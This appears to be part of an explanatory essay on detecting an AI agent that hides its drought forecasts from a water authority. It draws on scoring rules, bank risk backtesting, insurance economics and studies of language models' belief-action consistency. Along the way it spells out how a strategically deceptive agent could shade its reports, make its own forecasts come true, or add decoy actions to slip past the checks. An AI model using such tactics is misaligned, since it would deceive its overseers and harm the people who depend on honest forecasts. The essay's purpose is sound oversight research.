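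For the reservoir, a likelihood ratio gives a rough idea of how long a comparison would take. If a shock follows an alarm, the ratio shifts by a factor of 8.2 in the benchmark's favour, because the benchmark gave the shock a probability of 82 percent and the silent agent gave it 10 percent. A month with neither an alarm nor a shock shifts the ratio in the same direction by only 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. A false alarm or a shock without an alarm shifts it by a factor of five in the agent's favour. On average, the ratio grows by about 21 percent a month and reaches 100 to 1 in the benchmark's favour after roughly two years.

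The northern agent is informed and poses as ignorant, which is the reverse of the fraud in the theorems and much easier. Any test that passes an honest official who knows only the 10 percent base rate must also pass an agent that reports the same forecast, and the agent needs no random strategy to do this.

Comparing the agent's reports with the benchmark shows that they are poor but not why, since an honest agent with a bad model would fail in the same way. The authority can narrow down the cause by giving the benchmark the agent's own model and sensor data, which makes lack of skill a much weaker excuse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaving agents are weakening, so the agent's written reasoning can't be relied on to show what it predicted.

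### Paying for accuracy

Instead of trying to prove that the agent hid an alarm, the authority can make hiding one expensive. For this it needs a strictly proper scoring rule, one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating its true probability. The Brier score qualifies. If a shock has probability p and the agent reports r, its expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

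The agent can't change p(1 − p), so it does best by setting r equal to p. A small change to the rule can remove this incentive. If the authority penalized the gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, an agent that put the probability of the event at 82 percent would do best by reporting 100 percent.

After an alarm, reporting 10 percent instead of 82 adds 0.72², or 0.5184, to the agent's expected score. Suppose an honest report would bring an inspector, so the agent can gain 2 by overdrawing only if it hides the alarm, and nobody traces a hidden overdraw. If the authority cuts the payment by k for each Brier point, the lie doesn't pay when

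0.5184k > 2, or k > 3.86

If the others were certain to trace the overdraw, it would be worth only 0.97 to the agent and a rate of 1.87 would be enough. Hiding alarms also worsens the agent's score in quiet months. Saying 2 percent in those months and 10 percent after an alarm would reveal its alarms, so to hide them it has to say 10 percent every month. With nine quiet months for every alarm, this lowers the necessary rate from 3.86 to 3.47.

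The authority could apply the rate to the difference between its own Brier score and the agent's. An agent that always forecast 10 percent would then earn nothing. At a rate of 3.86, an honest agent would earn 3.00 when a shock followed its alarm and lose 2.56 when the alarm was false. Over all months, it would earn an average of 0.22 a month, compared with 3 from cooperating.

This arrangement works even for alarms that no benchmark can detect, because the forecast can be judged by what the river does. Foster and Vohra note that proper scoring rules are useful for comparing forecasters but can't validate a single one, since the best achievable score depends on the unknown process that produces the outcomes. The authority can still pay for a lower score without knowing the lowest one possible.

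However, the agent doesn't have to say 10 percent. If the authority responds only when a forecast reaches some threshold, the agent can report a number just below it, and small lies are very cheap under a squared penalty:

| Authority responds when the forecast is | Agent reports | Added to expected Brier score | Rate needed to outweigh a gain of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 10% | 0.5184 | 3.86 |
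| 30% or more | 29% | 0.2809 | 7.12 |
| 65% or more | 64% | 0.0324 | 61.73 |

The authority can reduce this problem by strengthening its response gradually as the forecast rises. Suppose the agent gains in proportion to how far it understates the risk, up to 2 for the full 72 points. At a rate of 3.86, its best report after an alarm would be 46 percent. Doubling the rate would raise that to 64 percent. The agent would still understate the risk, but an authority that knew roughly what the agent stood to gain could correct for much of the understatement.

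### Whether payment matters to an AI agent

The payment goes to the northern district, and the agent has no use for money, so the payment influences the agent only if someone has linked it to the agent's behaviour. The district might instruct the agent to maximise total income, including what the authority pays for forecasts. The agent's developer might use the scores in training. Or the district might replace an agent whose forecasts cost too much.

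Instructions are the most direct method, because a deployed model may never learn from its scores. But the agent then has to compare a payment in July with the value of water in May, and it may do this badly. If it thinks hiding the alarm is worth 3 when it is worth 2, a rate of 3.86 won't stop it.

Training an agent on scored forecasts may not make it report honestly. It could learn to forecast accurately on thousands of practice questions where it gained nothing by lying, and still lie about the one drought where it did gain. Practice questions where the agent would gain by lying would be a better test, though it might recognise them as practice.

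An agent trained to be honest may report its alarms without payment. The payment is still useful because it gives the district less reason to replace the agent with a less honest one. If the district never passes the incentive on to the agent, the authority gets poor forecasts but pays nothing for them.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

Scoring rules reward honesty only if the report doesn't affect what happens. Suppose the authority asks for the chance that the reservoir will fall below its trigger level in June, and the agent honestly says 82 percent. The authority cuts the quotas, and the chance falls to 30 percent. The agent's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is now 0.48. If the agent had said 30 percent and the authority had done nothing, the chance would have stayed at 82 percent and the expected score would have been 0.42, so the agent would have scored better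 by giving no useful warning.

The agent can also make its forecast come true. If it thinks a shortage is 82 percent likely, it can report 100 percent and pump until the shortage is certain. At a rate of 3.86, this improves its expected payment by 0.57, and the agent also keeps the water it pumped.

For the reservoir, the Monday questions are about the inflow upstream of both districts rather than the water level, because neither the quotas nor the pumps affect that inflow.

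Forecasts of power prices are harder to score, because an operator who hears that a spike is likely may bring more plants online and prevent it. The operator could ask for the chance of a spike if it does nothing, and score only the occasions when it does nothing. But it would normally act on every high forecast, so it would never score the ones that matter. To test them, it would have to ignore some high warnings at random. If it ignored one in ten, it would have to reward the agent at ten times the rate to keep the incentive the same, and customers would sometimes pay for a spike that the operator could have prevented.

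### How supervisors check banks' risk forecasts

Banks have produced something like forecast logs for decades. A large bank may use its own model to estimate its trading risk, and the estimate helps determine how much capital it must hold against losses. Holding capital is expensive, so the bank gains by making its risk look low, much as the northern agent gains by making a drought look unlikely.

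The international standard is *Internal models approach*, from the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors. Each day the bank states its value at risk, the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. A day counts as an exception if the loss is larger or the bank can't produce the figure. Over 250 trading days, an accurate model should have about 2.5 exceptions.

The bank makes two counts, and the larger one applies. The first uses its actual profits and losses. The second uses what it would have gained or lost if it had kept the previous day's positions, so that the forecast is judged separately from anything the bank did afterwards.

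The number of exceptions over the 250 days puts the bank in one of three zones, and its capital requirement depends on a multiplier:

| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber (formerly yellow) | 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 | 1.70, 1.76, 1.83, 1.88 or 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

A bank must explain every exception. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier or may forbid the bank to use its model. Individual trading desks face a similar test, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must use a standard formula to calculate its capital.

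The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why one pass mark isn't enough. It calculates how often the test would reject an accurate model, and how often it would accept models whose losses exceed the stated limit on 2 or 3 percent of days instead of 1 percent:

| Reject the model at | Accurate model rejected | 2% model accepted | 3% model accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
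| 5 exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 exceptions | Below 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

No cut-off keeps both kinds of error low, so the committee uses the amber zone for results that either a good or a bad model could plausibly produce. These figures assume that the days are independent. Collecting 250 monthly outcomes from a reservoir would take almost 21 years, and weekly forecasts of the same drought wouldn't count as separate evidence.

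The Basel test has the same weakness as the calibration check on the northern agent. It counts exceptions but doesn't check whether the bank's estimate rises before dangerous days. The green zone also allows some understatement, since a bank with no exceptions can have four without its multiplier changing. A payment based on the Brier score has no such allowance, because every understated forecast lowers the payment on average.

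*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines how well the system worked for 16 large commercial banks between 2002 and 2013. Its main sample has 497 observations, each covering one bank for one quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 that accurate models would produce. But the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. Over the whole period the forecasts would have looked slightly cautious, although they failed badly during the crisis, when supervisors most needed them.

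A crisis could produce exceptions even if banks report honestly, because past data are a poor guide when markets suddenly become more volatile. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with itself over time and removed shocks common to all banks in a quarter. When a bank's equity, the owners' money available to absorb losses, fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. Holding riskier assets wouldn't explain this, since the bank should then report a higher value at risk.

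Begley and colleagues tested whether the weaker banks just had worse models by comparing banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A green bank has strong reason to avoid a fifth exception, which brings extra scrutiny and higher capital requirements, while a yellow bank already faces many of these consequences. Banks just above the boundary had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. This comparison assumes that model quality doesn't change sharply at the boundary. That is plausible, but a fifth exception may itself be a sign of a faulty model, so some of the gap could still reflect honest error.

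*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) avoids part of this difficulty by comparing banks that lend together. It finds that banks with less capital report lower risk estimates than others in the same lending group. This resembles a cross-calibration test because each bank serves as a benchmark for the others, but nobody has to wait for a loan to fail.

The timing of the penalty also seems to matter. A bank that understates its risk saves capital now, when it is scarce, and faces a possible penalty later, when capital may be easier to raise. Begley and colleagues found that the link between low equity and exceptions was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress. They argue that penalties can fail when accurate reports matter most if they don't reflect how much more valuable capital is in a crisis.

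The authority's payments could fail for the same reason. If a severe drought doubled the gain from a hidden overdraw to 4, the rate would have to rise from 3.86 to 7.72. Doubling the rate only when a drought came would make the scoring rule improper. The agent would lose more by underestimating a drought than by overestimating one, so after an alarm that implied an 82 percent chance of drought, its best report would be 90 percent. The authority should set the rate before the agent answers, using something neither of them has to forecast, such as the price of water that Monday.

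## Inferring what an agent knew from what it did

An agent that hides a forecast of a likely shock can profit from it only by acting on it. If the northern agent reports a 10 percent chance of a shock every month but overdraws only right before droughts, its pumping predicts droughts far better than its forecasts do. This suggests that it knew more than it reported. The authority can check for this pattern by comparing the agent's forecast log with a record of the water it drew.

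The authority needs meters on the pumps for this, but the readings don't have to arrive in time to stop anything. A sealed meter that an official reads once a year would be enough.

### A record of 200 months

One reservoir would take almost 17 years to produce 200 monthly records, so suppose the authority pools them from many reservoirs that use the same agent. The agent always reports 10 percent. It gets 20 alarms, overdraws after each of them and otherwise keeps to its quota. The expected results are:

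| | Months | Shocks the reports imply | Shocks that follow | Share followed by a shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent overdraws | 20 | 2 | 16.4 | 82% |
| Agent keeps to its quota | 180 | 18 | 3.6 | 2% |
| All months | 200 | 20 | 20 | 10% |

If 10 percent were the right forecast in every month, shocks would follow about two of the 20 overdraws. The chance that they would follow 16 or more is about one in three trillion.

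The cross-calibration test required a second forecaster as good as the agent. Here the authority uses the agent's own pumping instead, so it can detect hidden alarms that its own system missed, provided the agent acted on them.

A single shock is weak proof that an agent hid an alarm. Suppose the authority believes that one agent in 20 hides its alarms, and that the others occasionally overdraw for reasons unrelated to the weather. It then finds that an agent overdrew once, just before a drought. By the likelihood ratio used earlier, this is 8.2 times as likely if the agent had an alarm, which raises the probability that it was hiding one from 5 percent to 30, so the agent is still more likely to be innocent. If the agent overdrew twice and a shock followed each time, the probability would be 78 percent, and for three out of three it would be 97 percent. Each overdraw with no shock after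 it would divide the odds by five.

These figures are valid only if the authority counts every overdraw. If officials check the meters only after a drought, every overdraw they find will have come before a drought, even if the agent can't forecast droughts.

Pooling can also overstate the evidence. One regional drought might hit ten reservoirs in the same month, and ten agents overdrawing just before it would be much weaker evidence than agents overdrawing before ten separate droughts. The pooled record also describes the agents as a group, and one district may have set up its copy differently, so the authority would need evidence from that district before penalising it.

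### Why the agent's goals don't matter

To set the payment for accurate forecasts, the authority had to know roughly how much the agent would gain by lying. Comparing reports with actions doesn't require this. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, give the exact condition. Once we fix the probability that the agent reported, its action should tell us nothing more about the outcome:

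Pr(shock | report, action) = Pr(shock | report)

Statisticians call this conditional independence. It holds for an honest agent because the agent's data affect its choice only through its belief about the chance of a shock. In every month when the agent believes that chance is 10 percent, it uses the same 10 percent to weigh what each action would bring with a shock and without one, so it is equally likely to overdraw in each of those months. The months in which it does overdraw are then effectively a random sample of the group, and shocks should follow them no more often than they follow the others.

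We did not need to know what the agent wanted. It could value water highly or hardly at all, and it could choose somewhat at random. Yamin and colleagues prove the result for a broad class of agents that tend to choose actions they expect to turn out well, though not always the best one. They also show that it holds for people who fear losses more than they value gains. So if shocks follow overdraws more often than the reports can explain, no agent in this class, whatever its goals, could have believed its own reports.

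The proof assumes that the agent's payoffs depend only on what it does and whether the shock comes. If dry soil makes water more valuable to the northern farms in May and also tends to precede a drought in June, the condition can fail even when the agent is honest.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Yamin and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks its actions and reported probabilities at random. It passes because its actions carry no information about the outcome, even though its reports mean nothing. They therefore also require the agent's choices to shift consistently as its reported probability rises. An agent that meets both conditions behaves exactly like some rational agent that believes its reports, but a sufficiently sophisticated liar could also meet them.

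For example, the northern agent could report 9 percent after an alarm and 10 percent otherwise. It would then overdraw in every month with a 9 percent report and in no other month, so its pumping would give no information beyond its reports. It would also meet the added condition, because the authority has not assumed whether the agent prefers to overdraw when a shock is more likely or less likely. But an ordinary calibration check would catch it immediately, since shocks would follow 82 percent of the 9 percent forecasts.

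By contrast, an agent that reports 10 percent every month passes the calibration check but fails the comparison with its actions. Over a long record, an agent that overdraws after every alarm and at no other time can pass both checks only by reporting 82 percent after an alarm. The authority should therefore run both checks.

The agent could also try to hide the pattern by overdrawing in quiet months. To remove the pattern completely, it would have to overdraw equally often with and without an alarm, which means overdrawing in nine quiet months for every alarm it exploits. With the earlier payoffs, the agent gains 0.97 from a traceable overdraw after an alarm but loses 3.60 from one in a quiet month, so it would lose far more from this disguise than it gained from the alarms. It would do better to act only on the few alarms where it expects to gain the most. An agent that overdraws twice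 in ten years leaves too little evidence for any statistical test.

### How models do when they have nothing to hide

The authority needs to know how often ordinary AI models fail a test before it treats a failure as evidence of concealment. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at high and at minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical diagnosis tasks. The tasks on heart disease and diabetes used real patient data, while those on children with a fever and babies who wouldn't stop crying used statistical models that a paediatric expert had built.

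For each task they drew 200 cases and ran each one five times. They asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate session, so that the first answer couldn't influence the second, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They then measured how much the decision improved a prediction of the true diagnosis that already used the stated probability:

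| Model | Average reduction in squared error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 4.9% | 1.3 to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8 to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 6.2% | −1.2 to 13.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1 to 24.3% |

A formal test rejected conditional independence for all 16 combinations of model and task. The gain in prediction is a better guide to how much this matters, and it was clearly above zero in only eight of them. The gain also varied widely by task, with an average reduction of 16.3 percent for heart disease and 2.1 percent for fever. Adjusting the stated probabilities to match how often patients had the condition didn't remove the violations, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain them.

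Nobody had given these models a reason to hide anything, yet their decisions contained information that their stated probabilities lacked. An authority that penalised every statistically significant violation would therefore punish honest agents. The size of a violation is more useful than its statistical significance. In the 200-month example, predicting from the agent's pumping as well as its constant 10 percent forecast would cut the squared error from 0.09 to 0.0324, or by 64 percent. That reduction is about four times the average for Llama and 13 times the average for GPT-5 at high effort. Those averages come from medical diagnosis, which is a rather different task, so the authority should measure its own baseline by testing the same agent on reservoirs where it has nothing to gain from a drought.

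A language model may also lack a stable belief for its actions to reveal. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each model received 16 separate prompts per case. In three, it had to state how likely something was, as a number, a range or a choice of words. In the other 13, it had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet on the diagnosis.

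They then looked for a single number per case, the model's inferred belief, that could account for all 16 answers. They estimated it from one kind of answer and used it to predict the other kind. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. The method worked in both directions, so a model's decisions alone gave a good idea of what probability it would state.

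For the best models, the single stated probability had more than 90 percent of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other answers. Smolin and Wilder also applied a version of Yamin and colleagues' test, using the inferred belief in place of the stated one. The decisions of capable models then contained little information about the outcome beyond that belief, with an average violation below 5 percent on the test's scale. The evidence suggests that innocent gaps between words and actions shrink as models improve, which would make a large gap in a strong agent more suspicious. But none of these models had anything to gain by lying, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would recover a belief that an agent was trying to hide.

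Another of their results affects how the authority should question an agent. In a smaller experiment with two models, they let each model reason about a case in several different ways and then asked for probabilities. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which line of reasoning it had started from. If the authority reruns the northern agent in July to ask what it expected in May, the rerun agent may arrive at a different forecast without lying. The log should therefore contain the forecast the agent made in the session when it decided how much to pump.

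Older models often acted inconsistently with their stated beliefs. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about future events on Metaculus. They then gave each model an imaginary $100 to bet at the market's odds and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. Each model bet on the side favoured by its stated belief at most 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models bet against their stated beliefs more often than not.

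The models could handle the arithmetic, since all but one always bet on the correct side when the question was about a fair coin. Their bets weren't random either, since the directions had a correlation of around 90 percent with the original ones when the researchers changed how much the models should value larger winnings. Pal and colleagues think the questions may have failed to draw out the beliefs behind the bets, and that the models may not have had fixed beliefs at all. Better calibration was a weak predictor of consistency, so an agent with an excellent forecasting record could still act against its forecasts.

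*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure. Models could often tell when they were likely to be wrong, but kept answering even when a wrong answer carried a heavy penalty and they could have declined.

These experiments show that an agent's words and actions can differ when it has no motive to hide anything, so a difference alone isn't evidence of hidden knowledge. If the northern agent pumped at random while reporting a 10 percent chance of a shock, its actions would make no sense given its forecasts, but shocks would follow its overdraws only 10 percent of the time, as it reported. The authority should be suspicious when the agent's actions predict shocks better than its reports do.

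### How economists tested car insurance

Economists used essentially the same test on people long before anyone applied it to AI. If a driver knows she is reckless and her insurer doesn't, she has good reason to buy fuller cover, and her choice of policy will help predict her accidents. Here the driver is the northern agent, the insurer is the authority, the choice of cover is the pumping and the accident is the drought.

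Chiappori and Salanié (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, applied this method to French car insurance. They grouped drivers who looked identical to the insurer and checked whether those with fuller cover in each group had more accidents. They used only inexperienced drivers, because insurers learn a lot from a long driving record, and such a record is difficult to include properly in the analysis. They found no evidence that drivers had private information about their risk. Chiappori (1999) explains the method in *Asymmetric Information in Automobile Insurance*.

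In an earlier study, what looked like drivers' private knowledge was probably information the insurer already had. Puelz and Snow (1994) examined policies from an insurer in the US state of Georgia and found that drivers who had accidents tended to have chosen fuller cover. But they left out past driving records, which insurers use to set prices, and assumed that risk affected the choice of policy linearly. As Chiappori recounts, Dionne, Gouriéroux and Vanasse later added the accident risk predicted from observable facts about each driver, and the accidents themselves then no longer helped to explain the choice of cover.

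The authority could make the same mistake with the seasons. Suppose that 100 of its 200 months fall in the dry season, when shocks follow 20 percent of months, and 100 fall in the wet season, when there are none. An agent with no forecast at all overdraws in 20 dry-season months, chosen at random:

| | Followed by a shock when it overdraws | Followed by a shock when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| All months | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 180 (9%) |
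| Dry season only | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |

The agent seems to foresee shocks when all months are compared, but within the dry season its pumping doesn't predict them. If the agent reported 10 percent all year, it knew more than it reported, because it could have mentioned the season. But the authority also knew the season, so the agent had no forecasting advantage. To detect such an advantage, the authority has to compare months in which it had the same information, including the season, the river's recent flow and its own forecast. The more the authority knew, the fewer months will match, which is another reason to pool data from many reservoirs.

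The direction of causation is also unclear in insurance data. Drivers may buy full cover because they are reckless, or become careless because they have full cover. Economists call the second moral hazard, and Chiappori notes that it produces the same correlation. At the reservoir, pumping can't cause the shocks as long as the authority measures them by the inflow upstream of the pumps.

The lack of a correlation also doesn't prove that nobody had private information. Cutler, Finkelstein and McGarry point out that in some insurance markets, lower-risk people buy more cover. One possible reason is that cautious people both insure themselves heavily and avoid accidents, which could cancel out the effect of reckless people buying more cover. Cohen and Siegelman reviewed the later research and conclude that the correlation exists in some markets and groups of policies but not in others.

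Pooling data from several reservoirs could mislead the authority in the same way. If half the agents respond to an alarm by overdrawing and half by saving water, the average draw may not change. The authority should therefore compare the full distribution of draws, not only the average.

### Innocent reasons for a suspicious pattern

Even after the authority has allowed for everything it knew, the northern agent's pumping may still predict droughts far better than the agent's reports do. Dry soil could explain this, because it makes the crops need more water in May and is also an early sign that less water will reach the river in June. An agent that only responded to the crops would then pump more before droughts without forecasting them.

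The authority can't settle this just by adding the soil readings to its analysis. If the agent's alarm comes from those same readings, then among months with equally dry soil, the authority will learn nothing more about the drought from the pumping, whether the agent was watering thirsty crops or exploiting a forecast.

With a software agent, the authority can instead run an experiment by replaying the May decision with the same soil readings but less snow in the hills. Less snow means less water in June but doesn't change what the crops need in May. If the agent pumps more when there is less snow, the crops' needs can't explain the difference.

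The agent may instead have learned a habit in training. If pumping hard after a certain pattern of river readings was often rewarded, training would have strengthened that response, and the agent might never form a forecast it could report. Yamin and colleagues would still count the information in its actions as part of its belief, because nobody can tell a habit from a forecast by watching a single kind of decision. The southern district suffers the same harm either way, but the difference matters to the authority, because a fine for false reporting won't make an agent report a forecast it never made. Retraining the agent, or changing the rule that tells it when to pump, is more likely to work.

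Smolin and Wilder's experiments suggest a way to tell a habit from a forecast. The beliefs they inferred helped predict the most capable models' decisions even in areas and kinds of question that they hadn't used to fit their statistical model. The authority could present the agent with an unfamiliar choice that depends on the same drought, such as whether to buy fodder for June or accept a bet on the river's flow. An agent that expects a drought should take it into account in those decisions too, whereas a habit that affects only the pumps would not influence them.

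The report may also have an innocent explanation. Perhaps nobody connected the program that answers the authority's questions to the one that runs the pumps, or the developer trained the agent to give cautious answers near the base rate. The authority could ask the district to connect the two programs and see whether the gap closes.

Finally, the agent may have been preparing honestly. Suppose it responds to each alarm by storing three extra units within its quota, while still reporting 10 percent. Its storage would predict droughts exactly as well as the overdraws did in the 200-month example, and it would fail the test just as badly. Failing would suggest that the agent probably had a forecast it didn't report. Whether it did anything wrong depends on what the districts' agreement allowed it to store and required it to disclose.
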